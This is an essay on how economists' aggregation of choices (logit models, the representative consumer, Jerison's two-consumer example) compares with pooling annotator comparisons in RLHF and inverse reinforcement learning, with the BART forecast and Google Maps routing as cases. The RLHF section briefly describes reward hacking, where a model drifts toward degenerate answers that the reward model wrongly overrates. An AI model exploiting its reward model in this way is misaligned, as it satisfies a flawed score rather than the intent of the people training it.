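# Combining consumers and combining annotators: where the economics of aggregation stops being a guide to value learning

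## What economists and AI developers do when they combine people's choices

Aggregation means combining many people's choices or preferences into one function. Economists add up what millions of shoppers buy and describe the total with a single demand function, or an imagined "representative consumer" who would have bought the same things. AI developers took up a similar practice in the late 2010s. They ask people to compare the outputs of a system such as a chatbot, fit one scoring function to all the answers, and train the system to produce outputs that score highly. This is a form of value learning, which means using human choices, ratings or behaviour to infer what an AI system should aim at.

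The two practices share much of their mathematics, and economists have known since the 1950s that combining people's choices can give misleading results. Their work is therefore a natural source of guidance on training AI systems, if the two practices are similar enough.

### Utility and the logit formula

Utility is a number for how much a person values an outcome. Nobody can observe it directly. An economist who sees a commuter take the bus can infer only that the bus had more utility for that commuter than the car did. But commuters who look alike in the data, with the same income and distance to work, still choose differently. Random-utility models account for this by splitting the utility of each option into two parts. One part is the same for everyone with the same observed characteristics. The other is specific to the individual, and the economist, who cannot see it, treats it as a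 random draw. Each person still picks the option with the highest total utility, but the model gives a probability for each option.

Daniel McFadden, the American economist who turned this idea into a working statistical method in the early 1970s, described its origin in Access Magazine. In a population with differing tastes, self-interest leads some people to one option and some to another, and attributes such as cost fix the point at which people switch. McFadden borrowed from earlier work in psychology on how people compare things. If the random parts are independent draws from one particular distribution, a slightly lopsided bell curve that bears the name of Gumbel, the probabilities become very simple. For two options A and B, with common utilities $u_A$ and $u_B$,

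$$P(\text{A over B}) = \frac{e^{u_A}}{e^{u_A}+e^{u_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_A-u_B)}}$$

Economists call this the logit formula. The chance of choosing A depends only on the difference between the two utilities. It is 50% when they are equal, 73% when A's is one unit higher, and 88% when A's is two units higher. The spread of the random part sets the size of a unit. Each option beyond the first two adds a term to the denominator.

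In the simple form, adding a third option never changes the odds between the first two. This is implausible when the third option closely resembles one of them, and McFadden later devised tests and more general models for such cases.

Statisticians call the two-option formula the Bradley–Terry model, after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. The formula doesn't specify where the randomness comes from. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), written for that year's Nobel prize in economics, psychologists had treated an individual's choice as inherently random. McFadden treated each individual's choice as fixed and attributed the uncertainty to the analyst's ignorance. On his reading, a 73% probability for the bus means that 73 out of 100 similar commuters prefer the bus and 27 prefer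 the car.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number as a reward, and adjusts to get higher numbers. This suits chess, where a win can count as 1 and a loss as −1, but nobody can write down a comparable rule for a good answer to a question about a divorce. Rawat (2026) points out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that people can say which of two answers is better even when they can't give either a meaningful score. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds a reward from such comparisons and has become the main way of making language models behave as their developers want. The developer usually starts with a model already trained on a very large body of text and then on a smaller set of good example answers.

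The developer next collects comparisons. The model produces two answers to a prompt, and an annotator, a person asked to compare or rate outputs, marks the better one. If annotators rank several answers at once, the developer often splits the ranking into pairs. Each record consists of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating these records like the answers to mathematical problems. Annotators follow instructions, belong to a culture and work under time pressure, and two reasonable annotators may disagree.

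Standard methods aggregate by putting all the records into one pool, and they make no use of who gave which answer. In their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) observe that such methods treat annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a common truth. That is close to the psychologists' reading of the formula and far from McFadden's.

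The developer then fits a reward model, a function that scores any output. It is typically a language model with an added part that produces a single number. Fitting means adjusting the model's parameters until the Bradley–Terry formula, with scores in place of utilities, gives the highest possible probability to the choices the annotators made. Another textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), presents this as the canonical way to build a reward model, and Rawat identifies it as a binary logit model. Economists estimate McFadden's model by the same method, maximum likelihood. The formula is also the same, although the options are whole passages of text instead of buses and cars, and a neural network replaces a short list of travel times and fares.

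Finally the developer trains the language model to write answers with high scores. The score has now become an optimization target, a quantity that the training makes as large as possible, subject to a penalty for straying from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0\big)$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\pi$ is the model in training, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far $\pi$'s answer probabilities have moved from $\pi_0$'s. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the weight of the KL penalty. Without the penalty, the model can drift toward degenerate answers that score highly only because the reward model is wrong about them, which developers call reward hacking.

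In the ideal case, training makes the new probability of an answer proportional to its old probability times $e^{r/\lambda}$. If one answer scores one point more than another, training multiplies the odds in its favour by about 2.7 when $\lambda=1$ and by about 22,000 when $\lambda=0.1$. Halpern and colleagues conclude that aggregation errors that look minor in the reward model can become large in the trained system.

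There are many variants. In direct preference optimization, the developer trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Rawat thinks this leaves the problem of aggregation unchanged. Other developers get some of the comparisons from an AI model that applies written principles, and keep most of the later steps the same.

### Inferring rewards from behaviour

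Inverse reinforcement learning, an older approach to value learning that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, infers a reward function from observed behaviour. For example, a computer records each situation a driver meets and each action the driver takes, and an algorithm then searches for a reward function under which that driving would make sense. The demonstrator performs the task, whereas an annotator in RLHF only judges the results. Rawat therefore does not class RLHF as an inverse problem, since its purpose is to obtain a reward and optimize it, not to explain behaviour.

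Inverse reinforcement learning resembles economics even more closely than RLHF does. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares it with the branch of econometrics that extended McFadden's model to sequences of decisions, where a choice today affects what is possible tomorrow. Both fields arrived at the logit formula, except that the utility of an option now includes the expected value of everything that follows from it. Both also face the problem that many different reward functions fit the same behaviour. For example, a driver who slows down outside a school may want to protect the children or to avoid being caught by a speed camera.

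### The representative consumer

McFadden's method starts from individual choices. A much older practice in economics treats a whole country's purchases as if one person, the representative consumer, had made them. A representative consumer is called positive if its choices match total demand, and normative if its preferences also rank outcomes correctly for the group's welfare. The economist Michael Jerison showed, with an example of two consumers, that a representative consumer can be positive without being normative.

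Even matching total demand is a tall order. In general the total depends on prices and on how much money each person has. One consumer with everybody's combined income can stand in for the population only if the division of that income makes no difference. William Gorman worked out, in papers of 1953 and 1961, when this is so. Everyone's spending on a good must rise with income at the same rate:

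$$s_i = a_i(p) + b(p)\,y_i$$

where $s_i$ is what person $i$ spends on the good, $y_i$ is that person's income and $p$ stands for the prices. The starting amount $a_i$ may differ from person to person, but the rate $b$ may not, and the same must hold for every other good. Suppose that $b$ is 0.3 for food. Moving $10 from one person to another then lowers the first person's food spending by $3 and raises the second's by $3, and the total stays put. If instead a rich person spends $1 of an extra $10 on food and a poor person spends $5, moving the money from rich to poor raises total food spending by $4, although prices and combined income are what they were.

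Real households differ in this way. Gorman's requirement is so strict that his representative consumer "almost never exists", according to *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation* (Sandomirskiy and Ushchev, 2024), though applied economists often assume one anyway. The paper studies a looser notion, an aggregate consumer whose preferences may depend on how income is divided among people. Such a consumer exists whenever each person, at given prices, divides their budget among goods in the same proportions whatever their income. Its preferences come from a weighted average, across the population, of the logarithm of what it costs each person to reach a given level of utility. Each person's weight is their share of total income, so someone with twice the income of another person has twice the weight.

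Pooling comparisons also gives some annotators more weight than others. Each comparison adds one term to the sum that the developer maximizes when fitting the reward model, so an annotator who judges 2,000 pairs counts for about as much as twenty who judge 100 each. Neither weighting is based on a view about whose preferences ought to count.

### The "mythical" user

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) provides the direct link between the two literatures. Gölz and colleagues argue that RLHF was designed for a single user, perhaps a representative one, whose choices are noisy but consistent with one utility function. Developers apply it to populations whose members want different things. The result is the utility function that best fits the pooled answers, which need not be any real person's. Gölz and colleagues call the imagined user with this utility function "mythical".

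For example, suppose 100 annotators compare A with B and 73 choose A. The fitted scores will differ by about one unit whether all 100 were nearly indifferent, each with a 73% chance of picking A that day, or 73 firmly preferred A and 27 firmly preferred B. In both cases the mythical user mildly prefers A, even though in the second case every annotator's preference is firm.

Economists handle mixed populations with the mixed logit model, which combines several groups with different utilities. McFadden and Kenneth Train showed that it can approximate any well-behaved random-utility model as closely as one likes. The model does not transfer easily to the annotators Gölz and colleagues consider, who carry no labels and may supply only one comparison each, because such data cannot be used to sort people into groups.

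The mythical user is also more misleading than Gorman's consumer, because its failures are harder to detect. When Gorman's condition fails, data on household budgets can reveal it. A Bradley–Terry fit produces scores for practically any population, as long as every option wins at least once against every other. A bad fit may indicate a problem, but in the example of the 73 and the 27 the fit is perfect.

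Real users care how well a system trained for the mythical user serves them. Gölz and colleagues measure this by average utility, the mean of everyone's utility from an outcome, and prove that RLHF can fall well short of the highest achievable average.

### Different aims

The two fields use similar mathematics, but Rawat and Rust point out that they infer preferences for different reasons, besides solving and estimating their models differently. Structural econometrics, the part of economics that estimates the preferences behind behaviour, does so to test theories and predict the effects of policy changes, including ones no government has yet tried. Inverse reinforcement learning does so to train agents, for instance to drive a car without anyone programming each manoeuvre. Rawat distinguishes more broadly between an "inference culture" aimed at understanding the world and a "control culture"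 aimed at acting in it.

Those labels make the contrast look cleaner than it is. Economists also use estimated preferences to work out which policy would leave people better off, and a government that follows their advice is acting on an aggregate of those preferences. Inverse reinforcement learning began partly as a way to model how humans and animals learn. RLHF is closer to control than either, because developers collect the comparisons only to train a model on them.

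How much of the economics carries over to value learning depends on three possible differences. The most obvious is purpose, since economists usually combine choices to predict or advise, while a reward model becomes the target of optimization. The people who supply the choices may also differ. Commuters choose for themselves and live with the result, whereas annotators mostly judge answers meant for somebody else, following the developer's instructions. The third possible difference is behaviour out of distribution, in situations unlike those the data came from. A demand function may have to cover a price that no shop has charged, and RLHF pushes a language model towards answers that no annotator has compared.

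## Travellers' choices used to forecast a railway and to recommend routes

In the early 1970s McFadden used commuters' choices to forecast how many people would ride a railway that had not yet opened. About fifty years later Google used drivers' choices to work out which routes Google Maps should recommend. Both projects used versions of the logit formula to fit utilities to real trips, so much of the difference between them lies in how the results were used.

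### The forecast for BART

The railway was Bay Area Rapid Transit, or BART, then under construction around San Francisco. Transport planners then relied on gravity models, which divide a city into zones and assume that travel between two zones rises with their size and falls with the travel time between them. McFadden (2002), in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models*, recalls two objections. The first was that zone totals hid the connection between people's choices and their circumstances, such as whether a car was free at the time of the trip. McFadden's team took as its motto "Zones don't travel; people travel." The second was that gravity models gave no useful forecasts for a new kind of transport.

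The team surveyed commuters in 1972, ran a larger survey in 1973 and interviewed the same people again in 1975, when BART was running. Kenneth Train, who worked on the project, set out the model and its results in *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test* (Train, 1977). The data came from 771 workers who drove alone, shared a car, walked to a bus or drove to one. The model was used to estimate how much weight these workers gave to cost, minutes in a vehicle, minutes on foot, waiting and transfers. It also included household facts such as the number of cars per driver. A minute of walking counted about 2.7 times as much as a minute on the bus. Adding ten minutes of walking a day to an option halved the odds that a worker would choose it.

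Nobody in the data had taken BART, but the team could describe it in the same terms as a bus, by its travel time, fares and transfers. They modelled it as three options, because people could reach a station on foot, by bus or by car. The model also needed a value for unmeasured factors such as comfort. Train based this on the bus, assuming for instance that walking to BART was like walking to a bus stop.

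The logit formula then gave each worker a probability for every option, old and new. Since the odds between the old options stay fixed, a new option takes travellers from each of them in proportion to its share. If a worker with an 80% chance of driving and a 20% chance of taking the bus were offered a train as attractive as the bus, the chances would become about 67% for driving and 17% each for the bus and the train.

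The team added people together only at this point. In his chapter of *Emerging Transportation Planning Methods* (1978), McFadden explains that a mode of transport's total share is the average of its shares in groups of similar people, weighted by group size. A group can be as small as one person. Averaging utilities first would give a different total, because the formula that converts utilities into shares is curved. Suppose half of a town is indifferent between train and car, and the other half lives so far from a station that the train's utility is four units lower. The first half takes the train 50% of the time and the second half 2%, for a total of 26%. An average commuter, for whom the train is two units worse, would take it only 12% of the time. A forecast based on a representative commuter would therefore have been wrong even if the team had known everyone's utilities exactly.

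### A prediction of 6.3% and an outcome of 6.2%

The official forecast in 1973 was that BART would carry about 15% of work trips. McFadden describes it as a loose gravity calculation with some boosterism added, and says his own team forecast 6.3%. The actual share in 1975 was 6.2%. BART also overestimated its total ridership for 1975, according to the planner Melvin Webber in Access Magazine, forecasting 258,500 riders when the actual figure was 131,400. Webber recalls that McFadden had projected about half of BART's figure before the trains ran.

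McFadden concedes that the team was partly "right for the wrong reasons". It overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport, so it underestimated how much access by car or bus would matter. It also predicted too much bus travel.

Train reports that the full model predicted 7.5% of workers would walk to BART, but only 0.6% did, or four people in a sample of about 635. With walking to BART included as an option, the model predicted a total BART share of 12.3%, against an actual 6.8%. Train then removed the option from everybody's choices, dropped the four people from the sample and recalculated the shares. All eight figures in McFadden's comparison equal the recalculated shares, rounded to one decimal place.

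| Way of getting to work | Full model: predicted | Full model: actual | Without walking to BART: predicted | Without walking to BART: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 53.2% | 59.5% | 55.8% | 59.9% |
| Carpool | 21.0% | 21.6% | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| Bus | 13.6% | 12.1% | 14.9% | 12.2% |
| BART | 12.3% | 6.8% | 6.3% | 6.2% |

The well-known match between 6.3% and 6.2% leaves out the option that the model got most wrong, and Train left it out after learning the outcome. The full model is still more accurate than the official 15%, but by a much smaller margin. Whatever McFadden projected before the opening, the match is weaker evidence for the method than it looks.

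Train considered several explanations. The original model assumed that a new option draws travellers from the old ones in proportion to their existing shares. This could have inflated the forecast for public transport, since a railway competes more closely with buses than with cars. But two models without that assumption still overpredicted total public transport use, by 35% and 22%, compared with 37% for the original. In a model Train fitted to data from after the opening, walking to BART had some unmeasured disadvantage that walking to a bus did not, and the earlier survey could not have revealed it. The team also made a data error. They derived the 1975 bus network from a plan for 1980 and removed the lines that did not yet exist, but forgot to lengthen the walks to those that remained. This probably explains much of the excess in predicted bus travel.

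### When errors about individuals cancel

A forecast of a total can be accurate even if it is wrong about everybody. Suppose a model gives each of 100 commuters a 6% chance of taking the train, and six of them take it. For each of the six, the prediction was 94 percentage points too low. For each of the other 94, it was 6 points too high. The two sets of errors are equal in sum, so the predicted share is exactly right. In symbols, the error in the share is the average of the individual errors:

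$$\hat S-S=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-c_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the predicted probability that person $i$ takes the train, and $c_i$ is 1 if that person takes it and 0 otherwise. $\hat S$ and $S$ are the predicted and actual shares among $N$ people. If the individual errors are unrelated and have no bias in either direction, the typical size of their average shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. For a share of about 6%, it is 2.4 percentage points with 100 people and less than a tenth of a point with 100,000.

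McFadden's comparison used about 631 people, of whom 39 took BART. With a sample of that size, chance alone typically moves the actual share by about one point, so the forecast's agreement with it to within a tenth of a point was partly luck.

In the data used for fitting, individual errors cancel completely because maximum likelihood, with a separate constant for each way of travelling, forces the predicted shares to equal the actual ones. Yet Train's model correctly predicted only 68% of the individual choices in those data, compared with 56% for a guess that everybody drove alone. The forecast of BART therefore tested the model in a way that its fit to the earlier shares could not.

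Averaging does not cancel errors that people share. The model overestimated the appeal of walking to BART for workers in general, and a sample a hundred times larger would not have corrected this. Train removed the error by deleting the option.

Cancellation also reduces error only in the particular total being calculated. The full model predicted that 61% of BART's riders would arrive on foot and 32% by car, but in the sample 9% arrived on foot and 77% by car. A planner who used the model to decide how much station parking to build would have provided about a quarter too little, even though the model greatly overestimated BART's total share.

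Economists have argued for decades about how much individual detail a forecast of a total needs. Zellner (2009), in *On the questionable virtue of aggregation*, discusses Yehuda Grunfeld and Zvi Griliches's well-known argument that aggregation is not necessarily bad. Robert Solow called the opposite belief one of the profession's deep-seated prejudices. The answer varies from case to case. Pesaran, Pierse and Kumar (1989), in *Econometric Analysis of Aggregation in the Context of Linear Prediction Models*, studied employment in forty British industries and firmly rejected the hypothesis that the industries could be combined without loss. Both sides in such disputes agree that forecasts should be judged against the total that later appears in the statistics.

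### Route choices in Google Maps

Google Maps recommends routes to people who care about tolls, hills, road surfaces and awkward turns as well as travel time, but nobody has a reliable list of how much each of these matters. Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, inferred the trade-offs from 110 million trips by people using the app's navigation. Rawat and Rust cite the study as the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning.

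The method treats the world's roads as a network of about 200 million segments. Each segment has a reward, usually negative, and a route's score is the sum of the rewards along it. In the classic version, the probability of a route is proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the route's score. This is the logit formula with every possible route to the destination as an option.

The fitting algorithm starts with a guess at the rewards and compares each real trip with the routes that those rewards make likely. It raises a segment's reward if drivers use the segment more than the rewards imply and lowers it if they use it less, repeating this until predicted and actual use are close. Doing this for the whole planet takes an enormous amount of computing, and most of the paper is about reducing it. Barnes and colleagues' version considers many continuations for the next few segments, then assumes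 that the driver takes the single best route from there. Limiting the first stage to ten segments gave the best routes and made training 70% faster than the classic version.

The final reward function has 360 million parameters, but only about 144,000 belong to a neural network that scores segments by general features such as travel time, distance and road type. The rest are individual adjustments, one for each segment. Many of the largest adjustments correct mistakes in the map. In Nottingham, for example, Google's data marked a road as private because it had a gate, so Maps sent drivers on a long detour down a narrow street. Drivers knew that the gate was almost never closed and went through it. The algorithm learned a large upward adjustment for that segment, and Maps began to recommend it.

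These adjustments account for more than half of the improvement. In a test on nine metropolitan areas, the route chosen using the existing hand-tuned costs exactly matched the driver's route in 42.7% of trips. The neural network alone raised this to 46.3%, and adding the adjustments raised it to 50.3%. Some of what the algorithm learned was therefore about particular roads rather than what people want from roads in general.

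The headline result of *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) is a 16–24% improvement in "route quality", measured by the route match rate, the percentage of trips in which the traveller took exactly the route the system would suggest. For driving worldwide, this rate rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, a relative gain of 15.9%. The 24.1% figure is for mopeds, scooters and other two-wheelers, and comes only from the nine test areas because Google had no worldwide data for these vehicles.

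Exact match is a strict standard because a route that differs by one side street counts as a failure. The overlap between the suggested and actual routes, a more lenient measure, rose from 69.1% to 72.1% for driving worldwide.

### Drivers with unusual tastes

Barnes and colleagues fit a separate reward function for each region, and accuracy falls when they apply one region's function in another. They do not fit a function for each person, so two people in the same region who ask for a route between the same places get the same answer from the learned rewards. They suggest personalization as future work.

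Suppose 95 out of 100 drivers prefer a main road, and five, who are nervous in heavy traffic, prefer a lane that takes four minutes longer. The fitted rewards may describe this population perfectly, giving the main road a probability of 95% and the lane 5%. But Maps recommends the route with the highest score rather than drawing one at random from these probabilities, so it recommends the main road to all 100 drivers. The match rate is high, at 95%, but it would be the same if every driver got an unsuitable route on one trip in twenty, which is a much milder problem than five drivers getting one every time.

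It is hard to say how often this matters. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compared one reward function for a group of drivers with a separate function for each. The shared function captured common preferences, but the personal ones fitted individuals better. However, it studied how people handle a car in traffic, which may vary more than their choice of route.

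In *Scalable Unsupervised Multi-Criteria Trajectory Segmentation and Driving Preference Mining*, Barth, Jepsen and colleagues (2020) studied routes directly, using 1.3 million trips in Denmark. For each trip, they estimated how much weight the driver gave to travel time, congestion, crowded surroundings and the number of intersections. A route computed with these weights covered 74% of the driver's actual route on average, compared with 70% for a route based on travel time alone. The difference nearly disappeared on long trips. Even the four-point difference overstates the benefit of personalization, because they tested each set of weights on the same trip they had used to estimate it.

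This suggests that pooling does the average driver little harm, at least for these four criteria. The result is less reassuring for drivers with unusual tastes, because they have little effect on an average. The criteria also leave out tolls, scenery and fear of motorways. Fewer than half of the trips were optimal under any combination of the four, which means many drivers were stopping on the way, making mistakes or pursuing something the data did not include.

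A driver who dislikes the suggested route can ignore it, and Maps usually offers a few alternatives, so the harm from pooling is small here.

### Adding up errors and acting on them

Whether individual errors matter depends on what the aggregate is used for. Suppose a model predicts that Ann will take the train and Ben will drive, but Ben takes the train and Ann drives. The ridership forecast is still exactly right, because the two errors cancel. If the same predictions are used to recommend routes, Ann and Ben both get bad advice, and neither error offsets the other.

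A recommender also has to choose, and choosing the highest score favours options that the model overrates. If ten routes are equally good and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1, the errors largely cancel in the average of the ten scores, but the highest score is on average about 1.5 too high. In Spokane, Google's map wrongly marked a road as drivable although posts blocked it. A search for the best route will find false shortcuts like this one. The learned rewards put a large penalty on the blocked segment, which removed the shortcut.

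The contrast does not entirely match the division between economics and AI, because economists also make predictions beyond their data, and in these two cases they went further. McFadden's team had to predict the use of a railway that no commuter had ever taken, and its largest error came from a feature of the railway that was absent from the old data. Google mostly recommends roads that many people have already driven. Its 360 million adjustments would be useless for a new road, which could be scored only from the neural network's general features. McFadden described transport entirely by such features and borrowed constants, because he could not have forecast the use of a new railway otherwise.

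Google also judged its route recommendations by the match rate, which measures how well they predict the routes people take. Calling this "route quality" assumes that people take the routes that are best for them. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that some trips are poor choices and that the learned rewards will partly reflect them. If most drivers don't know about a quicker and more pleasant road, a system that recommends it will score lower each time one of them takes another route. The drivers also had navigation switched on, so many were probably following a route that Maps had already suggested. A match may therefore reflect that suggestion as much as a preference for the road. BART's commuters had no such navigation advice when McFadden's team first surveyed them.

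The BART forecast succeeds if the total is right, even when that is because errors about individual travellers offset each other. The match rate is calculated trip by trip, so such errors still lower it. This difference depends on how a model is used. A city could add up the route probabilities from Google's rewards to forecast traffic on a bridge, and errors about individual drivers would again cancel. If BART had used McFadden's model to tell each commuter how to get to work, an accurate total would not have helped a commuter sent on a long walk to the station.

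## Jerison's two consumers: an aggregate that predicts correctly and ranks wrongly

McFadden's forecast could be right about BART's total and wrong about individual commuters. Even a model that perfectly predicts a group's total purchases, at every price and income, can be a bad guide to what is good for the group. Michael Jerison showed in 1984 that a representative consumer can buy exactly what a group buys in total, yet prefer one situation to another when every member of the group has the opposite preference.

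In *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, Kirman (1992) used this result to attack macroeconomic models that treat all households as one. He thought it was easy to find papers that equate the representative's gains with society's, but declined to name any for fear of angering colleagues.

The 1984 example has two consumers with fixed shares of total income and fairly ordinary preferences. The disagreement in it is tiny. Jerison (1997) reports in *Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers* that a payment of less than 0.5% of total income would remove it, and then constructs an example with a much larger disagreement.

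### Two consumers and a doubled price

Jerison identifies the consumers and goods in the larger example only by number, but names make it easier to follow. Carla and David always have equal incomes, initially $100 each. Meat and bread both cost $1 a unit. Carla spends about 81% of her budget on meat. David always eats three units of meat with one of bread, so he buys 75 of meat and 25 of bread.

The price of meat then doubles. David needs $175 to afford the same basket. Carla's old basket would cost $181, but she can replace some of the meat with bread, and $175 leaves her exactly as well off as before. Both therefore need a raise of 75%. At intermediate prices their needs differ slightly. With meat at $1.50, Carla needs $138.70 and David $137.50.

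Jerison now gives each of them the unusual habit of buying much less meat and much more bread whenever that person is worse off than at the start. The habit doesn't change which situations each considers as good as the start, so both still need $175. Jerison checked numerically that their total purchases remain those of a single consistent consumer.

To find out how large a raise this representative consumer needs, one can add up many small price rises. For each, the necessary compensation is the amount bought times the rise. If $t$ is the price of meat, $c(t)$ is the income per person that keeps the representative as well off as at the start, and $\bar x$ is the average amount of meat that Carla and David buy at that price and income, then

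$$c'(t)=\bar x\big(c(t),\,t\big),\qquad c(1)=100$$

When the price first rises by a cent, Carla needs 81 cents and David 75, but each receives the average, 78. Carla is now slightly worse off than at the start, so she cuts back on meat. Average purchases fall, so the next cent seems to require less compensation. Before long David is also worse off than at the start and cuts back. From then on they buy so little meat that further rises in its price appear to cost them almost nothing. By the time meat costs $2, the representative consumer needs only about $112.

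These people buy little meat because they have become poorer, but the calculation treats their small purchases as a sign that the price hardly matters to them.

Suppose the price of meat is now $2 and each person has $150. The representative consumer prefers this to the starting situation, since it would need only $112 to be as well off as before. Carla and David both prefer the starting situation, since each would need $175. A government that relied on the representative consumer would therefore choose the new situation, which both people reject, even though the representative perfectly predicts their total purchases.

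A direct comparison of the group's purchases in two situations never contradicts the preferences of all its members. If the group could afford its old total purchases in the new situation with money to spare, at least one member could afford their own old basket with money to spare, and would be better off. In the example, the group can't afford its old purchases in the new situation or its new purchases in the old one, so the representative's ranking comes from linking many choices at prices in between.

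Kirman explains the result with a simpler diagram with two consumers and two budgets. The representative's indifference curves, which join bundles of equal utility, fit the total purchases at both budgets but rank them in the opposite order to the consumers' own curves. Jerison objects that these curves match total demand only at those two budgets, so they do not describe a representative consumer in the strict sense. Further observations might rule them out. In Jerison's examples, the curves match total demand at every budget, so more data on total purchases could not reveal that the ranking is wrong.

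### How large the disagreement can be

Dow and Werlang (1986), in *The consistency of welfare judgements with a representative consumer*, had already found a disagreement larger than the one in Jerison's first example, but it required incomes to jump at certain prices. The case of Carla and David needs no such jump and still holds if their preferences change slightly. But it requires bread to be an inferior good, one that people buy more of as they get poorer. Jerison's 2006 version of *Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers* adds that disagreements this large require a Giffen good, a rare kind of good that the representative buys more of when its price rises.

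Under more usual assumptions the gap is small. Most macroeconomic models use a representative consumer who divides the budget in the same proportions at any income. If this consumer spends fixed fractions of the budget on each of two goods and one price doubles, the compensation it needs can differ from what the real consumers need by at most about 6%. Jerison also examined a calculation by Robert Lucas, in which the representative would give up 42% of its initial consumption to raise consumption growth from 3% to 6% a year. The largest disagreements Jerison could construct for that change in growth were about 2% and 3%, far too small to explain a preference that strong.

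These bounds weaken Kirman's objection as a criticism of everyday macroeconomics, but its logic still holds because the bounds depend on assumptions about preferences that matching total demand does not guarantee.

### Positive and normative representative consumers

Jerison's representative consumer is positive, because its choices match total demand, but it is not normative. In *Revealed Preference and Aggregation*, Cherchye, Crawford and colleagues (2015) quote Gorman's description of the positive representative as an odd chap who may be "radiantly happy when those he represents are miserable".

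A social welfare function combines everyone's utilities into one number. In the lecture slides *Aggregate Demand* (Oyama, 2025), a positive representative is normative relative to such a function if the actual division of income maximizes that function at all prices and total incomes. A family might come close to this by dividing its money to do as well as possible by an agreed standard. There is no reason to expect a country's income to be divided this way, and Jerison proved that a typical division of income is not optimal for any social welfare function.

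A positive representative requires much less. Gorman's condition need not hold if income is divided by a fixed rule, such as equal halves. Total demand then depends only on prices and total income, and it must be consistent in the way one person's demand would be. One requirement is that, after compensation for lost purchasing power, a rise in the price of tea affects coffee purchases as much as an equal rise in the price of coffee affects tea purchases. This symmetry holds automatically with only two goods, which is why Jerison could build examples so freely.

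Jerison found that with three or more goods, small changes in people's preferences usually destroy the symmetry, so even a positive representative is a special case in theory. But data on a country's purchases over time rarely contradict the existence of one. An economist can easily find that a single imagined consumer fits the national statistics and assume that this fit justifies using that consumer to judge welfare.

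*Social welfare and the unrepresentative representative consumer* (Jerison 2023), the published version of the 1984 paper, shows that matching total demand does not make a representative consumer's preferences a guide to social welfare, because the match can occur even when the division of income is not optimal by any standard. But Dow and Werlang proved that, even without an optimal division, the representative's rankings agree with some social welfare function whenever they never contradict a preference that all the consumers share.

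That function may still be a bad one. Jerison notes that a representative's preferences give more weight to richer people, because they consume more. A planner who cares most about the poor could reject the representative's ranking even if it never contradicted a unanimous preference.

### What the spread of purchases adds

We can't tell from total or average demand whether a positive representative is also normative. Any smooth preferences a representative might have could come from a population in which everyone has exactly those preferences, so the representative ranks options as they all do. Jerison showed that a different population can produce the same total demand even though the representative sometimes ranks options the opposite way from everyone in it.

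Maes and Malhotra (2024), in *Beyond the Mean*, show that the variance of purchases, which measures how much they differ from person to person, can help. Suppose one person buys 20 units of food and another buys 40, at about $1 a unit, and both then receive an extra $10. If each buys three more units, they buy 23 and 43. If the light buyer adds one unit and the heavy buyer adds five, they buy 21 and 45. The average rises from 30 to 33 in both cases, but the gap between the two buyers widens only in the second.

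The widening matters when the price of food rises. A rise of 10 cents costs the heavy buyer about $4 and the light buyer about $2. The heavy buyer cuts five units for every $10 of lost income and the light buyer cuts one, so the loss of income alone makes the heavy buyer cut two units and the light buyer 0.2, or 1.1 on average. A representative consumer with average purchases and an average response to income would lose $3 and cut only 0.9. An economist using this representative would attribute the remaining 0.2 to a willingness to switch to other goods, and so would overestimate how flexible people are and underestimate how much higher prices hurt them.

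In general, the error equals the covariance between how much people buy and how strongly their purchases respond to income. Maes and Malhotra prove that a positive representative gets the average willingness to switch right, at all prices and incomes, exactly when the spread of purchases does not change with income:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial y}\,\mathrm{Var}(q)=0$$

Here $q$ is what a person buys and $y$ is income. With several goods, the covariances between purchases of different goods must stay constant too. The test assumes that each person chooses consistently. It requires less than Gorman's condition, because people's responses to income may differ as long as those responses are unrelated to how much people buy.

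Maes and Malhotra's test requires the representative to track people's average gains and losses, so a population can fail it even if its representative never opposes everyone. French, British and American household data are consistent with purchases spreading out as incomes rise, which would fail the test. Yet Jerison showed that when income shares are fixed, the division of income can be optimal for some social welfare function only if purchases do not bunch together as incomes rise.

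### Jackson and Yariv's theorem

Economists often skip demand and write down a utility function for the representative, from the same family as the functions they assume for real people. Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, asked when this is legitimate. Suppose that $V(x;a)$ is the utility of outcome $x$ to a person whose tastes, such as aversion to risk, are described by the number $a$. The representative must also have some taste number, and its utility must equal the weighted average of everyone's utilities.

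If each person has their own allocation and the representative evaluates the average one, this works only if

$$V(x;a)=c\cdot x+h(a)$$

An extra unit must be worth the same to everyone, however much they already have. Differences in taste can only add a constant, which never affects a choice. This rules out the ordinary assumption that $100 matters more to a poor person than to a rich one.

The condition is looser if everybody shares the same outcome, such as a public park:

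$$V(x;a)=h(a)\,f(x)+g(x)$$

People may now differ in how much weight they give to one consideration, $f$, as long as they agree about the rest, $g$. If they all value a park's size equally but differ over how much its quietness matters, the representative gives quietness the average of their weights.

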